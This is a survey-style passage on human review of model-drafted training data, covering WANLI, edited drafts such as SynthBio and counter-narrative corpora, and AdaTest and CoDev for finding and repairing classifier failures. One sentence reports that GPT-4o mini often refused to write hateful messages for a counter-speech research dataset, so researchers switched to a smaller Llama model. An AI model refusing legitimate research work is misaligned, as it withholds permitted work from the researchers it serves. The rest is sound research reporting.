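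Most revisions were small. About three quarters left a sentence between one word shorter and two words longer. Some made GPT-3's text more fluent, while others clarified the relationship between the sentences, as when a reviewer changed "will decline" to "has declined" to match the premise.

The strict rule on revisions came from pilots in which reviewers who had more freedom to rewrite often brought back the familiar artifacts. Even in the main collection, many edits made the examples much simpler. This is some of the best evidence for having people filter drafts rather than write examples, because the reviewers slipped into the old habits once they began to write.

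The reviewers were carefully chosen, however. Of the 300 workers who took a qualification test, 69 passed and 62 contributed to the final dataset, averaging about 3,800 reviews each. The researchers sent workers individual feedback and removed the careless ones. They paid 12 cents per review, and the median reviewer earned $22.72 an hour. Reviewing cost about $28,500 in total before platform fees, roughly forty times as much as drafting. Together, drafting and reviewing cost about 27 cents per finished example, less than the $0.50 to $1.00 that Kiela and colleagues give for a validated example in SNLI, MultiNLI or ANLI, though their figures may include costs that this one leaves out.

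### Results against larger datasets

Liu and colleagues tested WANLI by fine-tuning RoBERTa on 103,000 of its pairs and comparing that model with RoBERTa models trained on other data. They used eight tests from other projects, five of which have only two labels, entailment and non-entailment. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | MultiNLI (393,000 pairs) | Most ambiguous part of MultiNLI (103,000) | MultiNLI, SNLI and ANLI (943,000) | WANLI (103,000) |
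|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI Diagnostics (many linguistic phenomena) | 68.5 | 65.0 | 68.8 | 72.7 |
| HANS (misleading word overlap) | 78.1 | 74.9 | 78.7 | 89.3 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 52.7 | 54.4 | 63.4 | 81.4 |
| Winograd NLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 56.1 | 62.3 | 58.5 | 67.3 |
| NQ-NLI (does a sentence support an answer?) | 62.3 | 62.1 | 62.9 | 64.2 |
| Adversarial NLI | 32.4 | 32.7 | excluded | 41.1 |
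| FEVER-NLI (does a passage support a claim?) | 68.3 | 67.4 | excluded | 70.1 |
| BIG-Bench NLI (four small sets) | 64.7 | 68.8 | 71.1 | 85.2 |

Models trained on WANLI beat those trained on MultiNLI on all eight tests, with about a quarter as much data. On HANS, the score was 11 points higher. That test contains pairs such as "The nurse thanked the pilot" and "The pilot thanked the nurse", which share every word although neither entails the other. Adding MultiNLI's human-written pairs to WANLI lowered the scores to 82.0% on HANS and 36.8% on ANLI. The gains were about as large with T5, a model that was not used to choose the drafts.

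Liu and colleagues exclude comparisons in which the training and test data share a source, so they don't count the ANLI scores of models trained on ANLI, the FEVER-NLI scores of models trained on FEVER-NLI, or WANLI's score on its own test set. Their claim that WANLI wins every remaining comparison holds only if they also leave out the FEVER-NLI scores of models trained on ANLI, which reach 72.3%. ANLI and FEVER-NLI came out together and both draw on Wikipedia. These exclusions are fair in a test of generalisation, but a developer who cares about questions like ANLI's is better off training on ANLI. Models trained on ANLI and MultiNLI together score about 54% on ANLI's test, compared with 41% for WANLI. ANLI and WANLI also work well together, since adding WANLI to ANLI raised the ANLI score from 55.2% to 56.6% and the HANS score from 80.6% to 88.6%.

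Some of the margins probably overstate the benefit of the new method. The model trained on MultiNLI scores 32.4% on ANLI, which is no better than guessing, but ANLI's writers had set out to fool models trained partly on MultiNLI. Under the guidelines for WANLI's reviewers, a sentence entails a question if it answers it, which is also QNLI's rule. The guidelines also borrow from the design of NLI Diagnostics. The model trained on WANLI may therefore have learned labelling conventions that the MultiNLI model rarely saw, which could explain part of the 29-point gain on QNLI. The paper also reports a second, lower set of scores for the WANLI model, with 76.8% on QNLI instead of 81.4% and 75.4% on BIG-Bench instead of 85.2%. The WANLI model is still well ahead on both, but the exact margins are uncertain.

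On MultiNLI's own development set, the WANLI model scored about 80%, compared with 90% for the MultiNLI model. Liu and colleagues suggest that this test may not be a good guide to ability, which is reasonable given its artifacts. But training on adversarially written questions similarly lowered scores on ordinary questions. Training on a mixture of the two datasets kept the score within about a point of 90% but lost much of the gain on other tests.

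### Where the gain came from

WANLI differs from MultiNLI in several ways. It concentrates on unusual patterns, GPT-3 wrote its sentences, an automatic filter selected them, and two reviewers with detailed rules checked them. Liu and colleagues did not remove or vary any of these stages separately, because they thought each variation would require another large reviewed dataset. Their results therefore don't show that human review alone produced the gain.

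One baseline was a model trained directly on the 103,000 most ambiguous examples in MultiNLI, which are close to the set the seeds came from. It scored 74.9% on HANS and 32.7% on ANLI, about the same as a model trained on MultiNLI or worse. It also scored lower on NLI Diagnostics, although earlier work on ambiguous examples had suggested that training on them would help. So choosing ambiguous examples isn't enough, and the new sentences or the new labels must have contributed something.

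The label counts suggest that the reviewers' labels mattered. Liu and colleagues balanced both the seeds and the filtered drafts across the three labels, but only 15% of the finished pairs are contradictions. GPT-3 was bad at copying contradictions, probably because its training text mostly doesn't contradict itself. If a third of the reviewed drafts came from contradiction prompts, there were about 39,600 of them, but WANLI has only 16,142 contradictions. At most about two in five of those drafts, therefore, ended up with the intended label. Without review, the rest would have entered the training set with a label that the reviewers did not confirm.

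This is good evidence that the drafts needed relabelling, but it doesn't show that people had to do it. Training three models on the same pairs would test whether people were needed, without any new reviewing. One model would use the labels the prompts asked for, another would use labels from a strong NLI model, and the third would use the reviewers' labels. Liu and colleagues caution against removing people from the process, but their stated reason is that generated text can be offensive or biased.

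### Old artifacts and new ones

A fastText classifier that saw only the hypotheses reached 41.6% accuracy on WANLI, compared with 49.6% on an equally large sample of MultiNLI. The researchers had balanced the labels, so guessing would give 33%, and the classifier's advantage over guessing was roughly half as large on WANLI. Proebsting and Poliak's hypothesis-only classifier was far more accurate on the unfiltered drafts they collected, but they used a stronger classifier and a different prompt, so filtering is only one possible reason for the difference.

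WANLI's premises also help predict the labels, a fault that MultiNLI avoids by design. Every MultiNLI premise comes with one hypothesis for each label, so the premise alone doesn't help predict the label. In WANLI, a classifier given only the premises got 42.9% of the labels right.

The words that give away a label have mostly changed. "Not" and "no" still predict particular labels, but so do words such as "second" and "was", for no obvious reason. Liu and colleagues suspect this comes from the prompts, which used a different linking word and different groups of examples for each label. Similarity in meaning between premise and hypothesis has also become a weaker clue. In MultiNLI, entailed hypotheses are closest in meaning to their premises, neutral ones are further away and contradictions are furthest. In WANLI these ranges overlap much more, and neutral and contradictory pairs are almost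 impossible to tell apart by similarity.

WANLI's coverage of the world is narrower than MultiNLI's. SynthBio, a set of model-drafted biographies that people revised, was found to contain too many Western names. Liu and colleagues then counted the places mentioned in their own dataset, WANLI. The United States accounts for 46% of place mentions in WANLI and 26% in MultiNLI. Reviewers who see one pair at a time can't notice this, just as they can't notice SNLI's artifacts.

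Some patterns may be too subtle for any of these checks. Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, argue that balancing or filtering a dataset hides its remaining biases without removing them. They propose making the biases worse on purpose. Their method sorts a dataset into examples that fit its common patterns and examples that go against them, trains a model only on the first kind, and tests it on the second. Average accuracy across WANLI, ANLI, MultiNLI and a set of duplicate questions was 10 to 32 points lower than with training on the full data, depending on how they sorted the examples. Some drop is inevitable when a model never sees an exception, but WANLI and ANLI would be hard to divide this way if they had no common patterns left to exploit.

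### Pairs with two defensible labels

A kappa of 0.60 seems to count against the view that people judge well. Given WANLI's mix of labels, two reviewers would agree by chance about 39% of the time, so a kappa of 0.60 implies that they agreed on about 76% of pairs (0.39 + 0.60 × 0.61). For the remaining pairs, nearly a quarter of the total, the researchers chose between the reviewers' labels at random. Even a model that always identified both reviewers' labels would be expected to score only about 88% on a test made this way.

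Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. When two members of Liu's team separately labelled 80 of the disputed pairs, they agreed on only 49% of them. In one disputed pair, the premise is that violent crime has dropped by "almost half", and the hypothesis is that it hasn't dropped by half. One reviewer chose entailment and the other contradiction, and both readings are sensible.

In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) used WANLI's disputed pairs as seeds for a new dataset, AmbiEnt, in which linguists recorded every plausible reading. A newer version of GPT-3 drafted most of the pairs. The researchers then gave ambiguous pairs to crowd workers, nine per pair. One premise was "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car", with the hypothesis that the cat was not hit. Seven workers chose neutral and two chose contradiction. When the researchers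 replaced "I'm afraid" with "I'm worried", all nine chose neutral, and with "I'm sorry to share that", all nine chose contradiction. Across all the ambiguous pairs, agreement measured by Fleiss's kappa rose from 0.12 to 0.67 once the wording allowed only one reading.

So people judge these sentences fairly consistently, and much of the disagreement comes from asking for a single label. The WANLI pipeline probably makes such cases more common, because a sentence with two readings is also likely to make a model's probabilities fluctuate. Choosing a label at random discards useful information. In the AmbiEnt study, a model trained on both reviewers' labels for each WANLI pair predicted the exact set of acceptable labels 43.6% of the time, the best result of the six models tested. A comparable model trained on human-written data with multiple labels did so 15.8% of the time.

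### Later tests of WANLI

Other researchers have used WANLI as a hard test. Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Command R on 10,000 SNLI pairs each. All three then scored 91% to 93% on SNLI but only 61% to 63% on WANLI. DeBERTa-large, a much smaller model trained on all of SNLI, did about as well on WANLI, with 61.6%. But on the first round of ANLI, Gemini scored 72.7% and DeBERTa-large 53.2%. If WANLI were hard only because of the reasoning it requires, the larger models should have clearly beaten DeBERTa-large on it too. Some of WANLI's labels were chosen at random because annotators disagreed, and its conventions differ from SNLI's, which probably accounts for part of the difficulty.

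WANLI looks less impressive as training data in a later comparison than in the original one. In *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*, Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024) trained T5 models of three sizes on different NLI datasets and tested them on TRUE, a collection of 11 tests of whether a text is consistent with its source. The score is the chance that a model ranks a consistent text above an inconsistent one, so guessing gives 50%.

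| Model size (parameters) | Trained on MultiNLI | Trained on ANLI | Trained on WANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (60 million) | 63.5 | 51.8 | 65.2 |
| Large (770 million) | 77.8 | 81.5 | 79.7 |
| XXL (11 billion) | 82.8 | 83.0 | 83.7 |

T5 models trained on WANLI still beat those trained on MultiNLI at every size, but only by one or two points, and the middle-sized T5 did better with ANLI, which people wrote. On ANLI's own questions, the gain for the largest T5 was about five points, down from the nine that Liu and colleagues found with RoBERTa. On 490 new pairs from many kinds of text, which Hosseini and colleagues labelled themselves, MultiNLI was better at all three sizes, though this test may have favoured MultiNLI because a model trained on it wrote the hypotheses. It is also puzzling that the middle-sized T5 scored 92% on WANLI's own test set, above the rough limit of 88% and well above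 the largest T5's 86%.

Hosseini and colleagues also trained T5 on 671,000 pairs that models had both written and labelled. At every model size, T5 scored higher on TRUE with this dataset than with WANLI, by 2 to 7 points. But the dataset was more than six times as large as WANLI, and the researchers found that models usually needed about 300,000 of its pairs to perform well.

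## Editing a model's draft or suggestion

WANLI's reviewers could make only small changes, because people with more freedom to rewrite had brought back the old artifacts. Other projects have made editing the main job. An editor can add a fact that the model lacks, or fix a draft that a reviewer would have to discard. Editing can also be quicker than writing, since some of the words are already there, but the time saved ranges from more than four fifths to none, and some drafts slow people down.

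### Changing an existing sentence

In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) tried the idea without a model. They asked professional annotators to write NLI hypotheses for sentences from Wikipedia, and collected 8,500 examples under each of five sets of instructions. The baseline followed MultiNLI and gave annotators an empty box for each of the three labels. In one variation, each box started with a copy of the premise. In another, it started with a similar sentence that a program had found. In both, the annotators edited the text to fit the label. For example, one annotator changed "promote" to "demote" in a sentence about promoting Deaf people's rights to make a contradiction.

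Editing removed many of the artifacts. A RoBERTa model that saw only the hypotheses predicted 57.9% of labels correctly in the baseline data, 45.1% when annotators had edited a similar sentence, and 40.4% when they had edited the premise. In the baseline data, "never" was a strong sign of contradiction. In the edited premises, negation was no longer much of a clue, probably because annotators can change one word of an existing sentence instead of negating the whole sentence. Editing similar sentences worked less well than the 45.1% suggests. A hypothesis-only model trained on those examples scored 50.7% on MultiNLI, close to the 52.2% for one trained on the baseline, so it had learned much the same shortcuts.

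But the edited data were worse for training. The researchers trained RoBERTa on each dataset and then on eight other language tasks. Its average score was 72.2 with the baseline data, 70.3 with edited similar sentences and 69.6 with edited premises, compared with 67.3 with no NLI data. XLNet's scores had the same order, with smaller gaps. Bowman and colleagues suggest that people are more creative when they start with an empty text box, and that this is worth a few artifacts. The later experiment by Parrish and colleagues is consistent with this, since the linguists' rules also reduced artifacts without making the data better for training.

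Editing didn't save time either. Annotators took three to four minutes per premise under every set of instructions. Starting from a copy of the premise saves typing, but the annotator still has to think of a statement that is true, false or uncertain, which presumably takes most of the time. A model's draft might save more time because it can supply the idea as well as the words.

### Suggestions for adversarial writers

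Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021), in *Models in the Loop*, tested whether generative annotation assistants could make adversarial data collection cheaper. A worker highlighted an answer in a Wikipedia passage, and the assistant suggested a question for it. The worker could use the question, edit it, ask for another or write one unaided. As in *Beat the AI*, a question-answering model then tried to answer, but workers could also submit questions that it answered correctly. Three other workers checked each question, and the writer earned a bonus for every confirmed model error. The question-answering model, a version of ELECTRA with an F1 of 94.5% on SQuAD, was hard to fool.

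The researchers trained assistants on SQuAD, on the questions from *Beat the AI*, or on both. They also compared three rules for choosing which suggestion to show first:

- Likelihood: the question to which the assistant gives the highest probability.
- Adversarial: the question for which the question-answering model's answer has the fewest words in common with the intended one.
- Uncertainty: the question on which the question-answering model has the least confidence.

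The adversarial rule, like the screen for *Humanity's Last Exam*, often picks faulty questions, but the researchers hoped that workers could turn them into questions that were both valid and hard. In some settings a program also suggested the answer, so the worker mostly checked and adjusted.

The researchers compared twenty settings. Two had no assistant, three had an assistant but no model to beat, nine had both, and six had both plus suggested answers. Each setting produced 2,000 validated questions, and 1,559 workers contributed. The researchers then trained a new ELECTRA model on each set of 2,000 and tested each model on SQuAD, on the three test sets from *Beat the AI*, and on MRQA, a group of twelve question-answering datasets. The table shows four of the settings. Both assistants in it learned from the *Beat the AI* questions.

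| Setting | Median seconds per question | Confirmed model errors | F1 on SQuAD | F1 on questions written to beat BiDAF | To beat BERT | To beat RoBERTa | F1 on MRQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model to beat, no assistant | 57.2 | 0.63% | 85.7 | 43.5 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 52.0 |
| Model to beat, no assistant | 61.5 | 1.86% | 85.0 | 53.0 | 34.2 | 26.9 | 58.8 |
| Model to beat, likelihood rule, suggested answers | 38.5 | 5.63% | 83.8 | 49.7 | 40.3 | 30.7 | 55.9 |
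| Model to beat, adversarial rule, suggested answers | 44.2 | 9.46% | 83.9 | 48.7 | 36.2 | 30.3 | 55.2 |

Of the assisted settings where people tried to fool a model, the one in the third row was the fastest. It took 37% less time than unassisted adversarial writing and produced three times the rate of confirmed errors. The setting in the fourth row was one of the most effective at fooling the model. The median working time per confirmed error fell from about 81 minutes without an assistant to 16 minutes in the third row and 11 in the fourth.

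Most of the extra speed came from suggesting the answer. When the assistant suggested only questions, six of the nine adversarial settings were slower than working without it. With suggested answers, all six were faster. Workers also requested more suggestions when these included an answer, averaging 0.91 per question compared with 0.73. The 0.73 average means workers wrote at least a quarter of those questions without seeing a suggestion.

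Questions that fooled the model more often weren't necessarily better training data. One SQuAD-trained assistant that used the adversarial rule raised the rate of confirmed errors to 4.66%, two and a half times the unassisted rate. A model trained on the resulting questions did worse than the unassisted adversarial baseline on every test.

The gains from training appeared on the hardest tests, the questions written to beat BERT and RoBERTa. In the fastest setting, F1 rose by 6.1 points on the BERT questions and 3.8 on the RoBERTa questions. But the assistant had learned from questions collected in the same project as those tests, so it may have passed on their style. Results with assistants trained only on SQuAD support this. When workers used them to try to beat the model, training on the data they produced gave scores of 27.7 to 31.1 on the BERT questions, below the 34.2 for unassisted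 writing. The useful assistants therefore depended on a large earlier collection by unassisted people, and the 38.5 seconds don't include the time that collection took.

On the easier adversarial questions and on MRQA, no assisted setting matched unassisted adversarial writing. The best assisted scores were 51.8 on the BiDAF questions and 58.4 on MRQA, compared with 53.0 and 58.8 without assistance. These gaps mostly closed when Bartolo and colleagues added 2,000 ordinary questions from SQuAD to every training set. Ten of the fifteen assisted adversarial settings then beat the unassisted one on the BiDAF questions, and two beat it on MRQA. The fastest assisted setting came within half a point of the unassisted one on MRQA (59.7 against 60.1) and led by 9 points on the BERT questions. With so little data, the small differences could be chance, but the lead on the BERT questions is too large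 to dismiss.

### Two rounds of drafts

In a system like this, the worker still starts the example. For *SynthBio*, Yuan, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2021) instead had a model draft almost everything. SynthBio is a test set for turning a list of facts about a person into a short biography. The standard dataset for this task, WikiBio, takes its lists from the summary boxes in Wikipedia articles and its biographies from the text of the same articles. The box and the text often include different facts, and a model may already have memorised facts about famous people. SynthBio avoids both problems by using invented people.

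In the first round, a program chose each person's occupation (such as musician or spy), nationality, gender and birth date. A language model with 137 billion parameters then added a name, parents, a cause of death and other details. Six people checked the 2,793 resulting lists for mistakes, such as a saxophonist who lived before the saxophone was invented. They spent an average of 154 seconds on each list, and they edited 44% of the lists and discarded 2%.

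In the second round, a closely related model wrote three biographies for each list. Eleven people deleted claims the list didn't support, added facts the model had left out and tidied the prose, taking an average of 239 seconds per biography. They discarded 43% of the 8,304 drafts and changed 4,555 of the remaining 4,692, or 97%. Many of the changes were small, such as correcting a pronoun, but others must have been drastic, since the average edit altered 560 characters.

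Other people then rated samples from both datasets. SynthBio averaged 3.75 and WikiBio 2.5 on a 1-to-4 scale for faithfulness, meaning how closely a biography sticks to its list. SynthBio's biographies also mentioned 86% of the listed facts, compared with 44% for WikiBio's, and the two were equally fluent. SynthBio is clearly the cleaner test set, though WikiBio is easy to beat because nobody wrote its biographies to match the lists. The raters didn't score the unedited drafts, and nobody wrote biographies from scratch for comparison, so these ratings don't show how much the editors contributed.

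The editors also seem to have made the wording more varied. Distinct-2, the number of different word pairs divided by the total number of word pairs, rose from 0.12 in the drafts to 0.22 in the finished biographies. But the ratio also tends to rise as a dataset shrinks. Suppose two biographies have ten different word pairs each, and six of those pairs, such as "was born", appear in both. Together they have 14 different pairs out of 20, a ratio of 0.7. If an editor throws one biography away, the ratio rises to 1, although no wording has changed.

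SynthBio's editors threw away nearly half of the drafts, and the average length fell from 234 words to 112, so the total shrank from about 1.9 million words to 530,000. These figures imply that the number of different word pairs fell by half, from about 233,000 to 116,000. WikiBio's ratio of different word pairs to total words, 0.21, is more impressive than SynthBio's 0.22 because it comes from about 7 million words.

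Some errors survived both rounds. The instructions told editors to correct pronouns that didn't match a person's gender, but the finished biographies still contain these mistakes, especially for non-binary people. Editors also left in a Korean man who serves in the US military. Other faults, like SNLI's artifacts, are visible only across the whole dataset. About 5% of the invented people have a PhD, compared with 2% of the US population, and Western institutions and awards appear too often.

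### Editing compared with writing

Replies to online hate speech provide a better comparison, because experts have both written them and edited a model's drafts of them. Tekiroğlu, Chung and Guerini (2020), in *Generating Counter Narratives against Online Hate Speech*, trained GPT-2 on experts' replies and had it generate 2,700 pairs of hateful messages and replies. Five experts from a charity that counters hate speech accepted, edited or discarded each pair they reviewed. In some conditions, two non-experts had first scored each pair from 0 (unsuitable) to 3 (extremely good).

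| What the experts worked from | Expert seconds per finished pair | Non-expert seconds per selected draft | Selected drafts that experts kept | Repetition rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (they wrote the replies) | 480 | – | – | 2.72 |
| Unfiltered drafts | 76 | – | 45% | 3.56 |
| Drafts that both non-experts scored 1 or more | 72 | 215 | 54% | 4.31 |
| Drafts that both non-experts scored 2 or more | 49 | 703 | 72% | 5.70 |

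The repetition rate measures how many word sequences occur more than once, so lower is better. It uses windows of 1,000 words, so unlike distinct-2 it allows a fair comparison between datasets of different sizes.

Experts took less than a sixth as long to work from unfiltered drafts as to write pairs themselves, although the 480-second figure for writing comes from an earlier project, not a controlled comparison. Filtering the drafts first saved the experts a little more time but took a great deal of other people's time. Under the strictest filter, each pair took over 750 seconds of human work in total, more than an expert takes to write one. The replies also became more repetitive, because two reviewers agree most easily on bland ones such as "This is not true."

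The experts did little editing. Edit rate is the number of words inserted, deleted, replaced or moved, divided by the number of words in the final text. The rates in this study were between 0.1 and 0.2, and researchers often treat anything above 0.4 as heavy editing. The experts fixed drafts that needed a few words changed and discarded the rest, so much of the saving came from their freedom to reject drafts.

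*CATCH-ME if you RAG* (Bonaldi, Martone and Guerini, 2026), from the same institute, timed 23 fact-checkers and charity staff as they wrote and edited invented conversations in five languages. In each conversation, one person spreads hateful misinformation and another answers with facts from published sources. The experts wrote some conversations by hand, edited complete drafts of others, and built the rest turn by turn from a model's suggestions.

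| Method | Seconds per turn | Edit rate | Repetition rate before editing | Repetition rate after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing by hand | 236 | – | – | 2.5 |
| Editing a complete draft | 96 | 0.31 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Choosing and editing suggestions turn by turn | 165 | 0.42 | 10.3 | 7.9 |

Editing a complete draft took about 60% less time than writing, a smaller saving than expected from the 2020 figures. The edited text was still more repetitive than what the experts wrote themselves, and editing did little to reduce the repetition. Turn-by-turn suggestions saved less time and led to more repetitive text, but they came from a different model. The researchers used a smaller Llama model because GPT-4o mini, which wrote the complete drafts, often refused to write hateful messages one at a time.

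Bonaldi and colleagues measured time, repetition and sentence structure, but not which method gave the best replies. *Editing with AI* (2025) compared the quality of doctors' answers to patients' questions when the doctors wrote the answers themselves, edited a model's draft, or told the model what to change. Evaluators rated the edited answers above the written ones on all three measures, including accuracy and completeness. They marked 14 written answers as potentially harmful, compared with 7 edited answers and 5 produced through instructions. Most of the doctors changed little, so the better results were probably due mainly to the drafts. The answers also came out more alike, and one doctor worried about anchoring, in which a suggestion influences later judgment.

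Timings like these leave out training. For *Human-in-the-Loop for Data Collection* (2021), another project on replies to hate speech, three reviewers spent two weeks reading guidelines, studying edited examples and practising before they started on the drafts. Two weeks is a small part of a project that runs for months, as this one did, but not of one that needs a few hundred examples.

### When a blank page is quicker

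A simple calculation shows when a draft is worth having. Suppose that reading and judging a draft takes r seconds, fixing a usable one takes e seconds, and writing from scratch takes w seconds. If a share p of the drafts are usable, the editor reads 1/p drafts for each one they keep. Editing is therefore faster when

r / p + e < w

The same condition holds if the editor writes a replacement for each bad draft instead of moving on to the next. Suppose reading a draft takes 60 seconds, fixing it takes 60 and writing a text from scratch takes 240. An editor who skips bad drafts needs 135 seconds per finished text if four in five drafts are usable. If only one in four is usable, each text takes 300 seconds, and writing from scratch is faster. Editing therefore saves the most time when texts are slow to write but quick to check and the drafts are mostly sound.

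Editing a model's drafts may not have saved time in SynthBio. If the average editing time of 239 seconds per draft includes discarded drafts, each finished biography took about seven minutes of editing. This saved time only if writing 112 words from a list of about twenty facts takes longer than seven minutes, which Yuan and colleagues don't establish.

A better editing method can also save time. *onPanda* (Yang, Liu et al., 2026) describes a tool in which the annotator reads a model's answer up to the first mistake and corrects it, and the model then rewrites everything after that point. This helps because an early mistake often recurs later in the answer. The developers timed three annotators on 21 image descriptions. The median time was 330 seconds with the tool and 681 seconds with ordinary editing, though the averages were closer (516 and 711).

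The same annotators also tried ranking four answers and keeping the best, which took a median of 336 seconds. But only 11 of the 21 image descriptions had an acceptable answer among the four. Attempts averaged 684 seconds, so each usable answer took nearly 22 minutes, compared with under nine with the tool. The study is tiny and comes from the tool's developers, but it illustrates how choosing without editing fails when every candidate is bad.

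Suggested labels save time less reliably than drafted text. A label takes almost no time to write, and checking one properly requires reading the same text as choosing one. In *AnnoABSA* (2026), suggestions cut the time for labelling opinions from 34.8 to 24.2 seconds per example. But they saved no time in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), where annotators also had to rate each suggestion. They saved very little in *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025), where annotators labelled sentence meaning in detail. Annotators in that study made about 65% of the final sets of labels by editing the machine's versions and another 17.5% from scratch.

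Drafts with more errors take longer to read and fix. Doctors in *A preliminary study on evaluating Consultation Notes with Post-Editing* (2021) almost always edited a drafted note faster than they wrote one, but notes with more omissions or false statements seemed to take longer to edit. The comparison with writing favours editing, because the doctors always wrote their own note first and so already knew the case. In the hate speech project, experts also checked machine translations of finished conversations. They spent an average of 31 seconds per turn in Italian, where the translations were fairly fluent, and 180 in Maltese, where they had to rewrite much more. Even in Maltese, this was faster than the 236 seconds for writing by hand, probably because somebody had already worked out what to say.

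Lai, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2022) found in *An Exploration of Post-Editing Effectiveness in Text Summarization* that bad drafts did the most harm. They hired 72 freelance writers to summarise either British news articles or Reddit posts. Some wrote from scratch, some edited a model's summary, and some edited a person's. The human drafts for the Reddit posts came from the people who had written the posts, and were often careless or included details missing from the post. Editing these drafts took significantly longer than writing from scratch. The editors improved both the human and the model drafts for the Reddit posts, but the edited summaries were still worse than those written from scratch.

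For news articles, however, editing was about as good as writing from scratch, and working from the model's drafts looked faster, though the difference could be due to chance. Half of the people summarising news said they lacked background knowledge, for instance about cricket or British politics, compared with 8% of those summarising Reddit posts. A draft gave them a starting point. This help is risky, because someone who doesn't understand cricket is also less likely to notice a mistake about it.

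How much people edited had little to do with the draft's quality. Some rewrote everything in their own style, while others left even poor drafts mostly alone. A project therefore can't count on its editors to put more work into the drafts that need it. Lai and colleagues suggest withholding drafts that are likely to be poor, or showing a draft only after the person has written their own version.

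## Sorting a model's successes from its failures

Developers can use both a model's mistakes and its best answers to improve it. The mistakes, which an editor would remove from a text, show developers what the model hasn't learned. They can also train the model to give answers like its best ones more often. In both cases the model produces the output, and people mainly sort the good from the bad.

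### Drafting tests for another model

Adversarial data collection also looks for a model's mistakes, but a person has to think of each example. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, pass that work to a second model. In their system, AdaTest, a test is an input together with a statement of what the target model should or shouldn't do with it. For example, a classifier that labels text as positive, negative or neutral shouldn't label "I am a racial minority" negative. Testing runs in a loop:

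1. A person picks a topic, such as statements about identity, and supplies a few tests.
2. A program puts about seven of these tests into a prompt for a language model (GPT-3 in the experiments). It tends to place the tests that the target model handled worst near the end, where they have the most influence. The language model then drafts 25 to 150 new tests.
3. The target model answers every test, and the program ranks the tests by how badly it did.
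4. The person reads the top few, rejects the invalid ones, and files the rest under the topic or a new subtopic.
5. The accepted tests go into the next prompt, so the drafts move towards whatever the target model gets wrong.

One participant's series of accepted drafts began with "This is not good", which Microsoft's commercial sentiment classifier gave no chance of being positive. A few steps later it reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the classifier rated positive with 94% confidence.

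A person's check is essential because a test with a wrong expected answer also looks like a model failure and ranks near the top. Questions with wrong answer keys passed the screen for *Humanity's Last Exam* in much the same way. In one drafted test, the expected answer was that "I'm tired of being silenced" isn't negative, so the classifier failed the test by answering correctly.

In a first study, ten people with a background in machine learning spent eight minutes on each of eight tasks. They used AdaTest for half and CheckList, an earlier tool in which testers write their own tests or templates, for the other half. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. Earlier CheckList tests had found almost no errors by the same classifier on some of these topics, but participants discovered that it labelled "I really like this place" neutral and "I really liked this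 place" positive, a pair few people would think to try.

A second study involved 24 people with no technical background, half of them progressive and half conservative. They looked for acceptable political opinions that a toxicity filter would flag, first for five minutes with an interface like Dynabench's and then for ten with AdaTest. They found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. AdaTest always came second, so some of the gain came from practice, but Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that this could explain a factor of 2.5 at most.

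Participants also wrote opinions on behalf of the other political side. Six more people then judged whether they could see themselves posting statements written for their own side. They accepted those by genuine members about twice as often as those by outsiders. A person who confirms failures therefore needs to know the subject, even when a model writes the text.

### Fixes that break something else

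Once people have confirmed enough failures, a developer can train the target model on them. Ribeiro and Lundberg mix in an equal amount of the original training data so that the model doesn't get worse at what it already does well. The first fix often overcorrects, though. After a RoBERTa model had learned that neutral statements about immigration aren't negative, it often labelled strongly negative ones, such as "I oppose the Muslim ban", as neutral too. Developers can fix this by running the testing loop again on the repaired model, confirming the new failures and retraining.

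They tried this on sentiment analysis and on deciding whether two questions are duplicates. Repairing a topic took about three or four rounds and 40 to 55 tests on average. Repairing six topics raised accuracy on a hard set of question pairs from another project from 44.4% to 53.8%, while training on CheckList examples for the same topics lowered it to 32.9%. AdaTest reduced accuracy on ordinary data by a point or less. Models trained only on first-round tests tended to get worse on other topics, so repeating the rounds contributed to the improvement.

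A company team had used CheckList and GPT-3 to repair a model that finds tasks in emails and meeting notes. Two team members then tested the model with AdaTest for an hour, and one of them spent about three more hours fixing it. On two new test sets, F1 rose from about 66% with the earlier repairs to about 77%. The earlier repairs had also used GPT-3, so the gain probably came from checking each repair for side effects.

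*Collaborative Development of NLP models* (Khani and Ribeiro, 2023) makes that check more systematic. Its system, CoDev, lets several people each teach the same model a rule, such as "mentioning a religion doesn't make a sentence negative". CoDev trains a small local model on examples of each rule and a global model on all the data. GPT-3 drafts sentences on which the two models disagree, and the person teaching the rule labels them. Each label corrects whichever model was wrong. When somebody adds a rule, CoDev compares the new global model with the local model for every earlier rule, and people add more labels only where the two now disagree.

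When Khani and Ribeiro started CoDev from topics that AdaTest's users had declared fixed, it quickly revealed about five more kinds of failure in each. They also tested two conflicting rules about duplicate questions, examining 50 sentences on which a model's answer changed after it learned the second rule. AdaTest's data turned 24 right answers wrong and 2 wrong answers right, while CoDev's data turned 7 wrong and 5 right. The remaining sentences were presumably invalid or had no clear label, which leaves only 12 usable cases for CoDev. With a more compatible pair of rules, AdaTest's data turned 18 answers wrong and 18 right, while CoDev's turned 9 wrong and 20 right. CoDev did better on both pairs, though the numbers are small.

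Another experiment began with ten misleading product reviews, in which every mention of battery life was positive and every mention of skin was negative. Adding more reviews of the same kind left the model's accuracy on all battery and skin reviews at 80.7%, slightly worse than before. Adding the same number of examples chosen with CoDev raised it to 94.5%. But a strong classifier, not a person, supplied the labels, so this shows only that the system finds the right sentences to label.

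In a pilot with four users, the disagreements gradually moved to sentences that the users themselves didn't know how to label. That may be a sensible place to stop, but two people are most likely to want different labels for these sentences, and CoDev has no way to settle such disputes. AdaTest didn't let people record their doubts until a later version, described in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023), added a "Not sure" button.

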